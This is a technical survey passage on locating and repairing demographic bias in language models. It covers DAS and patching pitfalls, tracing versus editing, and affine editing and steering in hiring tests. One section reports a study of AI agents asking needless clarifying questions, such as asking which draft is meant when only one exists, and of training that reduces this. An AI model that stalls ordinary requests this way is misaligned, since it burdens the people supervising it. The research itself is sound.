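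Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John at the store. They applied DAS to an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, looking for information about which name came first. Exchanging the learned direction reduced the logit difference in favor of the correct name by 46.7%, while exchanging the whole block increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

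MLP blocks are especially prone to this. In GPT-2 small, each block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that carries the same information and passed their tests. They recommend searching there instead, as Nguyen and Tan did.

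Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the ignored part is a bad test, because neuron 3 fails it too. The part of neuron 3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and exchanging along this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. If the vector is scaled back to length one, it has the full effect, but so does the rescaled part of the supposedly illusory direction. So the objection holds in this small network, because the test doesn't single out the illusory direction with or without rescaling.

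They also argue that the effect in GPT-2 is small. The exchange changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues' measure would count a drop in the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% as a reduction of about 50%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

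Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and describe these cases as facts about the geometry of activations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block could contain two useful subspaces that normally cancel, though they think this unlikely. For tracing a swap, the comparison with the whole block matters more than which explanation is right. Copying everything the block computed didn't move the answer toward the source's, so the block as a whole doesn't carry the effect, even if copying one direction inside it can move the answer.

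### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) applies the same comparison much more widely. It measures how much further a learned direction moves the output than copying the entire activation at a position, which involves no training.

Exchanging a single direction of an activation can change the output more than copying the whole activation. Suppose the swap changes an activation by (1, 0), and the output changes by the sum of the two numbers. Copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. Exchanging only the direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis changes the activation by (0.85, 0.35) and the output by 1.21. The rest of the swap's change, (0.15, −0.35), would lower the output by 0.21. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only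 if the rest has the opposite effect.

Training with cross-entropy favors directions whose exchange changes the output more than actually changing the input would. For example, if changing the input would give the desired answer a probability of 80%, an exchange that also gives 80% has a loss of 0.22, while one that gives 99% has a loss of only 0.01.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models on up to 90 tasks. Copying the whole activation at the last vector before the output gives exactly the total effect, but the DAS effect there exceeded the total in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median DAS effect was 1.6 to 3 times the total, depending on the model. The learned direction also exaggerated the effect on held-out pairs. When they changed only the loss, to the squared difference from the total effect, the median result was within 3% of the total.

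In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. In one movie review, copying the whole activation at the verb "cherished" produced 9% of the total effect, while copying only the learned direction produced 86%. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed nearly all of the learned direction's effect, so the patch had worked mainly by changing where the model attended. DAS had an effect at 4,300 places where whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect, though most of these effects were small.

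In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammar tasks, and DAS had by far the largest effects. They suspected that DAS could impose almost any answer, so they also trained each method on arbitrary labels and adjusted its scores for how well it did on those labels. After the adjustment, a simple linear probe scored higher than DAS in models with 160 million parameters or more. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that the unadjusted DAS scores were typically two to three times those for copying the whole activation.

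For any learned direction or subspace, they recommend three steps:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the prompt, and use whichever effect is larger.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this one. Attribute any excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
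3. If the whole activation has no effect, don't conclude from the learned effect that the model uses this place.

They also recommend repeating the exchange with attention held fixed. The comparison measures only the size of an effect, so a direction can pass it and still represent the wrong thing. The experiments used models without instruction tuning, and none of the tasks involved decisions about people.

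### Did the race subspaces carry too much?

Nguyen and Tan also trained with cross-entropy, and their results contain a hint of the same problem. These are the acceptance rates before and after averaging the race subspace:

| Model and task | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 58% → 59.5% | 49.75% → 62.75% | 51.75% → 61.75% | 62% → 57.5% |
| Gemma, hiring | 63.75% → 66% | 62% → 67.5% | 62.25% → 67.25% | 69.5% → 66% |
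| Llama, admissions | 56% → 50% | 51.25% → 52.75% | 51.5% → 54.75% | 50.5% → 56% |
| Llama, hiring | 83% → 19.75% | 65.75% → 68.75% | 78.75% → 54.5% | 50% → 84.5% |

In all four cases, averaging moved the group that had done worst to first place and the group that had done best to last or tied for last. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but in Llama's hiring decisions a 33-point advantage for Asian over White applicants became a 65-point disadvantage.

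An inflated subspace would produce this pattern. Suppose changing a name raises the logit difference by 1, where the learned subspace contributes +1.6 and the rest of the activation contributes −0.6. Averaging the subspace removes the 1.6 and leaves the −0.6, so the bias reverses. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the averaging may instead have disturbed something else in such large subspaces.

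The test requires pairs of applications with identical qualifications. Nguyen and Tan compared their subspaces with the whole activation, but their source applicants had different grades as well as different names, so copying the whole activation was bound to do badly. A researcher could instead use Gustavo's application under both names, copy the whole activation at layer 10, and check whether copying only the subspace moves the answer further. If it does, they could retrain the subspace using a squared error that targets the whole activation's effect, average it again, and check whether the order of the groups still reverses.

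## Whether the place found is the place to intervene

Nguyen and Tan found race subspaces by exchanging them between applications, then averaged the same subspaces to reduce bias. Most attempts to repair a model's internals similarly trace the effect of the swap, then change the component with the largest traced effect. This assumes that the component carrying most of the effect is also the best one to change. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on facts and truthfulness, where it held up poorly. There is less evidence on demographic bias, and the results are more mixed.

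### Why the strongest component may be the wrong one

A component can have a large traced effect and still carry only part of a name's influence. A repair has to block every route through which the name substantially affects the output.

In an invented example, changing a candidate from a woman to a man raises the logit difference by 1. Head A, which reads the first name, carries 0.6 of this, so giving A the same average output for everyone should leave a gap of 0.4. But a later head reads the pronoun and is active only when A's signal is weak. With A neutralized, the later head adds 0.4, so the gap is 0.8. Patching A would not have revealed this, because patching replaces a strong signal for "woman" with an equally strong signal for "man", which keeps the later head inactive.

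Models other than GPT-2 also show this kind of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports it after the output of a whole attention layer was removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it across model sizes and families, though the repair was usually incomplete.

Several routes may also be active from the start. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines how a model updates a stored value in two artificial tasks. In one task, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and cutting a route of four connections removed 68.7%. The stored value took up one or two dimensions in both tasks, so a compact representation doesn't guarantee a single route.

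The component may also have other functions. In Chen and colleagues' search models, the gender heads also carried information about how well a document matched the query. The ranking may also depend on the prompts. Chandna and colleagues found that the connections most important for bias changed with the wording and grammar of the sentence.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes a different rule for facts, which is to edit the components that look a fact up rather than the later ones that extract it for the answer. It hypothesizes that such edits will be more robust, because anything left in the residual stream could reach the answer by another path. For a name swap, this would mean changing the early MLP blocks at the name instead of the late heads that read from it. But the model could still use a pronoun later in the text, and the edit could affect everything else the model does with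 the name.

Tracing can also miss a good place to intervene. Every component writes to the same residual stream, so a head whose output doesn't currently depend on names could be trained to cancel the bias, even though its traced effect is zero.

### Editing facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) provided the first strong evidence against the assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They studied 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and located each one by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, then restored the original MLP outputs in five neighboring layers. In their Space Needle example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect is the share of this drop that restoring the outputs recovers.

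Next, they replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. They repeated the edit at nine layers. If the location of a fact matters, edits should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is large. But at layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

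| Used to predict the success of an edit | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures slightly understate the usefulness of tracing, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are a fairer test. They added three more editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model answer correctly despite the noise. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these experiments, and although much was left to explain, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when the edit used the same noisy prompts as the tracing.

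Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. If so, an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They still see some value in tracing. Averaged over many facts, its results had pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. But tracing did not help choose which layer to edit for a particular fact.

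The location of an edit might matter more for bias than for facts. To replace a fact, an edit only has to push the model hard toward a new answer. To erase one, it only has to make the old answer less likely, and a strong push toward almost any other answer would do that. Correcting a hiring model requires removing the influence of the candidate's name while keeping the model's judgment of their experience, which a strong push toward Yes or No would not achieve.

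### Optimized edits at random heads

A common way to confirm a location is to edit it and see whether the behavior changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how weak this evidence can be. Wang and Veitch started from an existing method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful. It trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a fixed vector to the output of each selected head.

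Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads. They scored answers by truthfulness times informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by refusing to answer. The selected heads did much better than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect.

That is weaker evidence than it seems that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. The fixed vector comes from the difference between a head's average activations on true and false answers, and the method selected heads whose activations differed between the two. At a random head, this difference may be mostly noise, so the edit was likely to be weak there whether or not the head was a good place to intervene.

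To separate the effect of the location from the quality of the edit, they then used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edit worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as training all the heads, and it often worked just as well at the random heads. They also trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random, and 5 matched the full training, though none of those 5 had an accurate probe. If this sample is typical, around 200 of the model's heads would each be enough on its own.

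The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities of fixed answers instead of by what the model writes. Wang and Veitch also located truthfulness with probes, not activation patching, so they didn't test whether patching finds better places to intervene. Still, if editing a head reduces a model's racial bias, that alone is little reason to think the head carried the bias.

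### Demographic bias

The closest demographic equivalent is Chintam and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 small. Training the located heads worked better than training random heads on one gender-bias benchmark but not on another. They also trained all of the last four attention layers, which contain most of the located heads. This significantly reduced bias on WinoBias but not on CrowS-Pairs, while training only the located heads significantly reduced it only on CrowS-Pairs. The best place to intervene therefore depended on the benchmark.

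*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) compares where in a model stereotypes are readable with where they influence the answer. It uses questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The text states that the grandson was struggling, but when asked in Dutch, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the stereotypical answer, the grandfather.

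To find where the stereotype was readable, they added either the correct or the stereotypical answer to each question and trained a probe at every layer to tell the two apart. To find where information influenced the answer, they used attribution patching on the residual stream, for example between versions of a question with and without the decisive evidence. The probes did best in the middle layers, while estimated influence peaked at the final layer in all three models. The peaks were 36% of the model's depth apart in Qwen3-8B, 48% in Gemma-2-9B and 53% in Llama.

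This gap is less informative than it looks. Influence peaks at the final layer partly by construction, so the size of the gap depends mostly on where the probe peaks. The two methods also compared different pairs of texts. Influence first became detectable at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in the other two models, before the probes peaked at layer 15 in Llama and layers 21 to 23 in the others. Reading and influence therefore overlap over many layers.

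The ablation results are more useful for choosing where to intervene. Tumurchuluun and colleagues selected SAE features that responded differently to stereotypical and non-stereotypical answers, switched them off one at a time, and measured bias on a separate benchmark. They used four sets of SAEs, two trained on the same Llama model.

| SAEs | Features tested | Average change in bias score | Effects that reduced bias | Significant reductions |
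|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 535 | −0.055 | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-Scope | 744 | −0.016 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | 702 | −0.001 | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-Multi | 499 | 0.000 | 43.4% | 1.8% |

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant reductions about 2.5% of the time, so only Llama-Scope is clearly above that rate. The direction of the effect was also unpredictable. For disability, removing features raised the bias score by 0.280 on average with Llama-Scope and lowered it by 0.090 with Gemma-Scope. A feature's layer explained less than 0.2% of the variation in its signed effect. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* likewise found that ablating selected features could reduce or increase bias, depending on the task and how the features were chosen.

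Some of these changes may not come from the selected features. The researchers' formula doesn't add back the SAE's reconstruction error, and if their baseline was the untouched model, omitting that error could by itself shift the bias score. Ablating random features in the same way would show how large that shift is.

### Opinions a model represents but hardly uses

A model can also represent demographic groups accurately yet make little use of that information. Besides patching Mistral-7B, Robbani compared its internal representations with Pew survey data for 169 groups. For every pair of groups within a combination of attributes, such as race and religion, Robbani measured how differently the two groups answered the surveys and how far apart their activations were at a given place in the model. If older and younger Democrats answer similarly and both differ from older Republicans, a faithful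 representation should place the two Democratic groups close together and the older Republicans further away.

The correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.63, even after correcting for choosing the best of 1,089 places. One attention head in layer 11 matched the surveys significantly for all six combinations of attributes, though the match was weakest for race and religion.

Yet changing the whole identity in the prompt barely moved the predictions toward the new group's real answers. The shift was less than 2% of the average error, which is the small effect that limited Robbani's patching experiments, and 3.9% in an instruction-tuned version of the model. These figures count only movement toward the real answers, so the predictions may have shifted more in other directions. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points in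 the survey, but the model's predictions for them differed by only 1.7 percentage points.

Patching had its clearest helpful effect for race and political ideology, where the representations matched the surveys relatively poorly. Six combinations are too few to rule out a relationship between how faithful a representation is and how well patching it works, but editing the most faithful head would probably have changed the answers very little.

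A probe that read the layer 11 head directly mostly captured how people in general answer each question. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers were, but averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still. The probe could also hardly rank the groups on individual questions.

### Where located edits have worked

Some evidence also supports localization. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that, for simple tasks such as forming plurals and finding antonyms, the best layers for steering overlapped substantially with the layers where patching recovered the most. These ranges are 7 to 15 layers wide, so they narrow the search without identifying a particular layer. For stereotypes, Martra and colleagues describe earlier work in which Voria and colleagues traced each stereotyped association in BERT, an older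 language model, to between one and three neurons. Setting those neurons to zero consistently made the model less confident in the stereotype.

The most detailed case comes from *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), which studied a different kind of failure, in which AI agents ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to "ship the Sam draft now" asks which draft the user means, even though there is only one draft for Sam. In each of five models, the researchers found a layer where changing the activation along one direction turned 72% to 100% of these questions into actions.

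They then trained each model on corrections, once changing only the layers around the located one and once changing all layers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the located layers had 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million for all layers. The researchers measured the burden on a simulated supervisor, which combines the effort of watching the agent and correcting it. Burden fell from about 1.4 to 0.225 with the located layers and to 0.205 with all layers. But training all layers also made the model ask 11 to 14 fewer necessary questions per hundred, such as when there really were two drafts for Sam. Training only the located layers kept that loss within the limit of 10 that the researchers had set in advance.

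The other four models mostly showed the opposite. A run passed if it cut the burden and the number of corrections by at least half, kept nearly all the necessary questions, and preserved general abilities.

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Passed 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Passed 0 of 1 (stopped asking questions) | Passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Passed 0 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |
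| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Passed 0 of 3 | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

Training only the located layers was enough to teach Gemma "never ask", but not "ask only when the request is unclear". Learning the more selective rule required training 18 of the model's 26 layers. A hiring model could easily have the same problem, since accepting everyone is simpler than ignoring the name while still judging the résumé.

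Zavattari and colleagues tried two rules for predicting which models would suit localized training. One used the overlap between the located direction and a direction for answer style, and the other used the depth of the located layer. Both failed on new models, and the researchers decided not to fit a third.

Even the success on Qwen is weaker evidence than it seems that the place found is the place to intervene, because the experiment didn't include training an equally large block of layers elsewhere. Training fewer parameters may have protected the necessary questions regardless of where those parameters were, just as Chintam and colleagues' random heads did no more damage than their located ones.

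### A fair comparison of places

Testing the assumption properly requires applying the same intervention, at the same strength, to the located components, to random components and to all components. Wang and Veitch's results also suggest testing both a fixed edit and a trained one. Suppose a hiring model accepts white candidates 10 percentage points more often than Black candidates with the same résumés, and the tests give these invented results on new résumés.

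| Heads changed | Gap after a fixed edit | Gap after a trained edit | Accuracy lost after a trained edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten located heads | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Ten random heads (average of 20 draws) | 10 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| All heads | 4 points | 1 point | 4 points |

With the trained edit, the location of the ten heads made no difference to the repair, and changing ten heads did less harm than changing all of them, wherever the ten were. A researcher who ran only the fixed edit would miss this and conclude that the location was right. There would be a good reason to use the located heads if the random ones had left a gap of 6 points, or had lost 5 points of accuracy to reach the same gap.

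The random heads should come from several draws, because a single draw may do well by chance. Taking them from the same layers as the located heads tests the choice of heads, and taking them from other layers tests the choice of layers. Each random set should have as many trainable parameters as the located set.

Matching the strength of interventions is harder, because adding a vector of length 2 changes an activation of length 10 considerably but hardly affects one of length 100. *Predictive Memory Localization* (Jing, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore scaled its interventions to the typical size of the activations when comparing models. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) uses random edits of the same length as the real ones and also varies the strength, so that a null result can't be due to a single weak setting. In some cases, changing activations along a direction that a probe could read had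 no effect at any strength tested.

Zavattari and colleagues' control lacked this matching. Random directions flipped at most 1 of 74 questions, while the located direction flipped 72% to 100%, but at a stronger setting. At the same setting as the random directions, the located direction flipped only 12% to 20% of the questions in four of the models and 75% in Phi-4. These rates are still higher than for the random directions, but even at this setting the procedure moved activations much less along a random direction than along the located one.

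Knowing the right location in advance would also help. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one tracing method to check another shows only whether they agree, and both could be wrong. It instead chooses the parameters first and then trains new knowledge into them. Researchers could likewise train a demographic bias into known layers, then test whether tracing finds those layers and whether they are the best ones to change. A planted bias may be more concentrated than one learned from ordinary text, so success on this test would be necessary but not sufficient.

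A small trial may be the best way to choose between several candidate places now. Jing and colleagues tested 3,000 items from knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and tried to predict which interventions would change the intended answer without affecting related facts or general abilities. Measures of how clearly the activations separated the two answers added little to the predictions. The best predictor was the effect of the same intervention at a low strength, 0.1, which predicted the results at 0.25 and 0.5 with an AUC of about 0.8 in three models. For résumés, this would mean applying a weak version of the change at each shortlisted place, then measuring the gap between groups and the answers to unrelated questions before choosing one.

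## Choosing and applying a change to the model

Tracing can suggest where to repair a model, but not how. A repair could remove a concept direction, alter the output of a few heads, replace activations at whole layers or retrain some of the weights. It could apply at one token or all of them, weakly or strongly, and on every prompt or only those where the model seems biased. Researchers have made very different choices, and one of the most successful repairs in hiring doesn't use a traced location.

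### Three ways to change a projection

Most edits to a concept direction use one of three formulas. Here h is the activation, u is the unit-length direction, and b and c are numbers the researcher chooses.

Deletion: h − (h · u) u

Affine editing: h − (h · u − b) u

Steering: h + c u

Deletion sets the projection onto u to zero. Affine editing sets it to b, usually the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. Steering adds c to every projection, whatever it was before. In the earlier two-dimensional example, u is (0.6, 0.8) and the swap changes the activation from (2, 1) to (1, 3). Here is what each edit does to that pair:

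| Edit | Original activation | Swapped activation | Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 and 3 |
| Deletion | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 and 0 |
| Affine editing, b = 2.5 | (2.3, 1.4) | (0.7, 2.6) | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Steering, c = 1 | (2.6, 1.8) | (1.6, 3.8) | 3 and 4 |

Deletion and affine editing both make the projections equal. But deletion moves the two activations by 2 and 3, while affine editing moves each by 0.5. Affine editing is therefore less likely to produce values the later layers have never received.

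Both edits leave the part of the change that is orthogonal to u, so the two prompts' activations still differ. If the later layers use only that part, the edit has no effect. If they use only the projection onto u, the two prompts get the same answer.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that deletion is the smallest affine change that hides a concept from linear probes, provided that the activations average zero and vary equally in all directions. Real activations seldom meet these conditions, so the general formula rescales them first. Even then, a nonlinear probe may recover the attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to prevent this by training one network to compress an activation into a form independent of gender, and another to rebuild the activation from that form and a gender label. Their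 main example predicts professions from stored representations of biographies, so it does not test whether a language model would work normally with rebuilt activations in its middle layers.

Deletion and affine editing don't have to slow the model down, because they can be built into its weights. If a component's output is Wx, where W is a weight matrix, replacing W with W − u(uᵀW) deletes the direction u from all of the component's outputs. Adding the constant vector bu turns this into an affine edit. Choosing between editing activations and editing weights is therefore partly a matter of convenience, although an edit that applies only to some prompts can't be built into fixed weights this way.

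Steering does not change the distance between the two projections. It can still narrow the acceptance-rate gap, for example by raising every score until the model accepts nearly everyone. Steering also requires knowing which way to shift the scores, and the bias may not always favor the same group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording in job ads helped non-White candidates, while culturally coded wording hurt them. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most models rated women as more hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them, so steering that corrected the hiring ratings could widen the pay gap.

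Steering is better suited to cases where the output should have more of some quality. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) steers six models to reduce their bias against the dialect, choosing the steering strength for each model by comparing bias with fluency in standard English. Steering could caricature the dialect, but judges found it exaggerated in only 5.1% of the steered texts, compared with 35.2% of the unsteered ones.

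### Editing race and gender at every layer

Karvonen and Marks provide the main evidence for affine editing in hiring. They gave models 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changing the name and pronouns to signal a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which ruled out favoring historically disadvantaged groups. When the prompt was simple, the instructions worked, and interview rates hardly differed between groups.

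The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and culture, taken from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11, and the largest gap in any model was 12 points, averaged over the four instructions. All the gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the diversity statements from Meta's description made little difference.

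The gaps were also hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's description and answered only Yes or No. Asking them to reason briefly before answering removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% instruction brought them back. As in the Williams and Baker example, the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

For four models with public weights, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations instead:

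1. They ran short synthetic scenarios that differed only in race or gender, and averaged each group's activations over all tokens, separately at each layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the difference by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one.
3. They set b to the midpoint between the two groups' average projections.
4. While the model read the real résumés, they applied the affine edit for both race and gender at every token and every layer.

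The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on the résumés where only a college hinted at race (Howard or Morehouse for a Black candidate, Georgetown or Emory for a white one). Directions built from unrelated scenarios reduced this gap, so Karvonen and Marks argue that it was at least partly about race and not just prestige. That is decent evidence, though the model's race direction could overlap with how it represents prestige.

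In early tests, deletion worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because their activations are unusually large. Affine editing avoided this problem but had drawbacks. The acceptance rates below are for the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
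| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. Even if its race and gender gaps were both 12 points, the largest they report, and added together, the most favored group would be only 12 points above the average. Raising every group to that rate would therefore add 12 points. The actual increase was 13.5, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient as well as less biased. In the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

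One way to judge such a shift is to compare the model's answers with those it gives without the demographic information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for instructions such as "ignore race and gender". The instructions mostly reduced the gaps, but they moved the answers further from those the models gave when the information was actually missing, and often changed the overall share of Yes answers. An internal edit could fail in the same way, and running the edited model on anonymous résumés would help detect this.

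The edit also leaves some demographic information behind. Suppose the groups' average activations differ by (2, 1), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives (1, 2), which scales to a unit vector u of about (0.45, 0.89). Equalizing the groups' projections onto u removes (0.8, 1.6) from the difference and leaves (1.2, −0.6), which even a linear probe could use to tell the groups apart. The models may still represent the candidate's race and gender, but in a form that has little effect on these decisions.

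### What success without a location shows

Karvonen and Marks didn't identify where the bias arises before making the edit. In an exploratory analysis, they used attribution patching to rank SAE features about a quarter of the way through each model. Models with more race- and gender-related features near the top of the ranking seemed to become more biased in realistic prompts, but they drew no strong conclusion because there were few models and many ways to do the analysis.

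Editing every layer makes the exact location less important. If a later head writes race information back along the direction, the next edit removes it, so the model has fewer opportunities to compensate than it does after a repair at one component. Editing every layer may also explain why these directions transferred to new prompts, while Nguyen and Tan's averaging within a learned subspace at a single layer and token often didn't. However, the two studies also used different models, prompts and ways of finding the directions, so the number of layers may not be the reason.

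So a repair can work without targeting a few specific layers, at least in these four models. This doesn't show that the bias is spread over every layer, because the same edit at five layers might have worked equally well. It might also have lowered Gemma-3 12B's MMLU score by less than 3.7 points. Comparing the edit at the traced layers, at other layers and at all layers would settle both points. Repeating it with random directions at every layer would show how much of the improvement is specific to race and gender.

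### Editing twenty attention heads

In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) edits only selected attention heads in four small, older models. Jahan pairs WinoBias sentences by swapping "he" and "she", ranks the heads by how strongly small changes in their attention weights affect the model's loss on the pronouns, and keeps the top 20. For each of these heads, Jahan finds the four directions in which its output changes most between paired sentences and deletes them from that output.

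The alternative is to set the whole head to zero. The rankings Jahan tried shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the comparison mostly tests the edit rather than the choice of heads. The gap is the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points. Perplexity can be compared only within the BERT pair or within the GPT-2 pair.

| Model | Gap: unedited | Gap: heads zeroed | Gap: four directions deleted | Perplexity: unedited | Perplexity: heads zeroed | Perplexity: four directions deleted |
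|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |

Deleting a few directions clearly does less damage than deleting the whole head. It is less clear that either edit removes bias, because the gap also shrinks when the model assigns less probability to both pronouns. Suppose the model assigns 60% to "he" and 20% to "she", a gap of 40 points. If an edit halves both probabilities, the gap falls to 20 points, but "he" is still three times as likely as "she". Zeroing the heads in DistilGPT-2 more than doubled its perplexity, so lower probabilities for both pronouns could explain some of the fall in its gap. The change in the log of the ratio between the two probabilities would be a better measure.

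Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result. The only check on other data was StereoSet, where some categories moved toward the neutral score of 50 and others away from it. The overall score moved slightly further from 50 in all four models, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Jahan reasonably treats StereoSet as secondary because of doubts about its validity, but that leaves no independent evidence that the repair extends beyond the pronouns in WinoBias. Jahan also did not test random heads for comparison, and 20 heads are 28% of the total in the two smaller models.

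### Correcting only some answers

An edit that is always on can damage answers that were already fine. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore intervenes only when a linear classifier detects signs of bias in the model's activations. It then adds a steering vector built from pairs of biased and unbiased prompts. Li, Fan and colleagues built both the classifier and the vector from BBQ, the question set that was also their main benchmark, so good results on it may not carry over to hiring.

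When bias is rare, a detector can flag more unbiased decisions than biased ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are biased, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would then trigger corrections to 45 biased decisions and 95 unbiased ones. In a résumé test, it is also unclear what should count as a sign of bias, because a No to Tamika Williams may be fair, and the bias appears only in comparison with the answer for Todd Baker. Running both versions of the résumé would detect bias more directly, but it takes twice the computation and requires knowing which words to swap.

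Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, avoid the need for swapped examples. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether hospital patients had each of 16 diseases for which gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. Changing "male" to "female" in the prompt changed 25.1% of the answers overall and 53.5% for hypertension. (There was no paraphrase for comparison, so some of these changes may be responses to any edit.)

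Their method reads a provisional logit difference for Yes over No from the activation at each layer, using the model's own output weights. It then compares an early layer with the last one:

- If both favor the same answer and the preference has grown by more than 0.5, the method adds the early difference to the final one. An early +1 that grows to +3 adds 1 to the Yes-minus-No difference.
- If both favor Yes and the preference has grown by 0.5 or less, it subtracts the early difference. An early +2 that becomes +2.2 takes 2 away.
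- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

The first rule can correct an error when the model's written answer differs from the one its layers favor. The method changes only the scores of the two answer words, so it doesn't edit a traced component or directly use information about gender.

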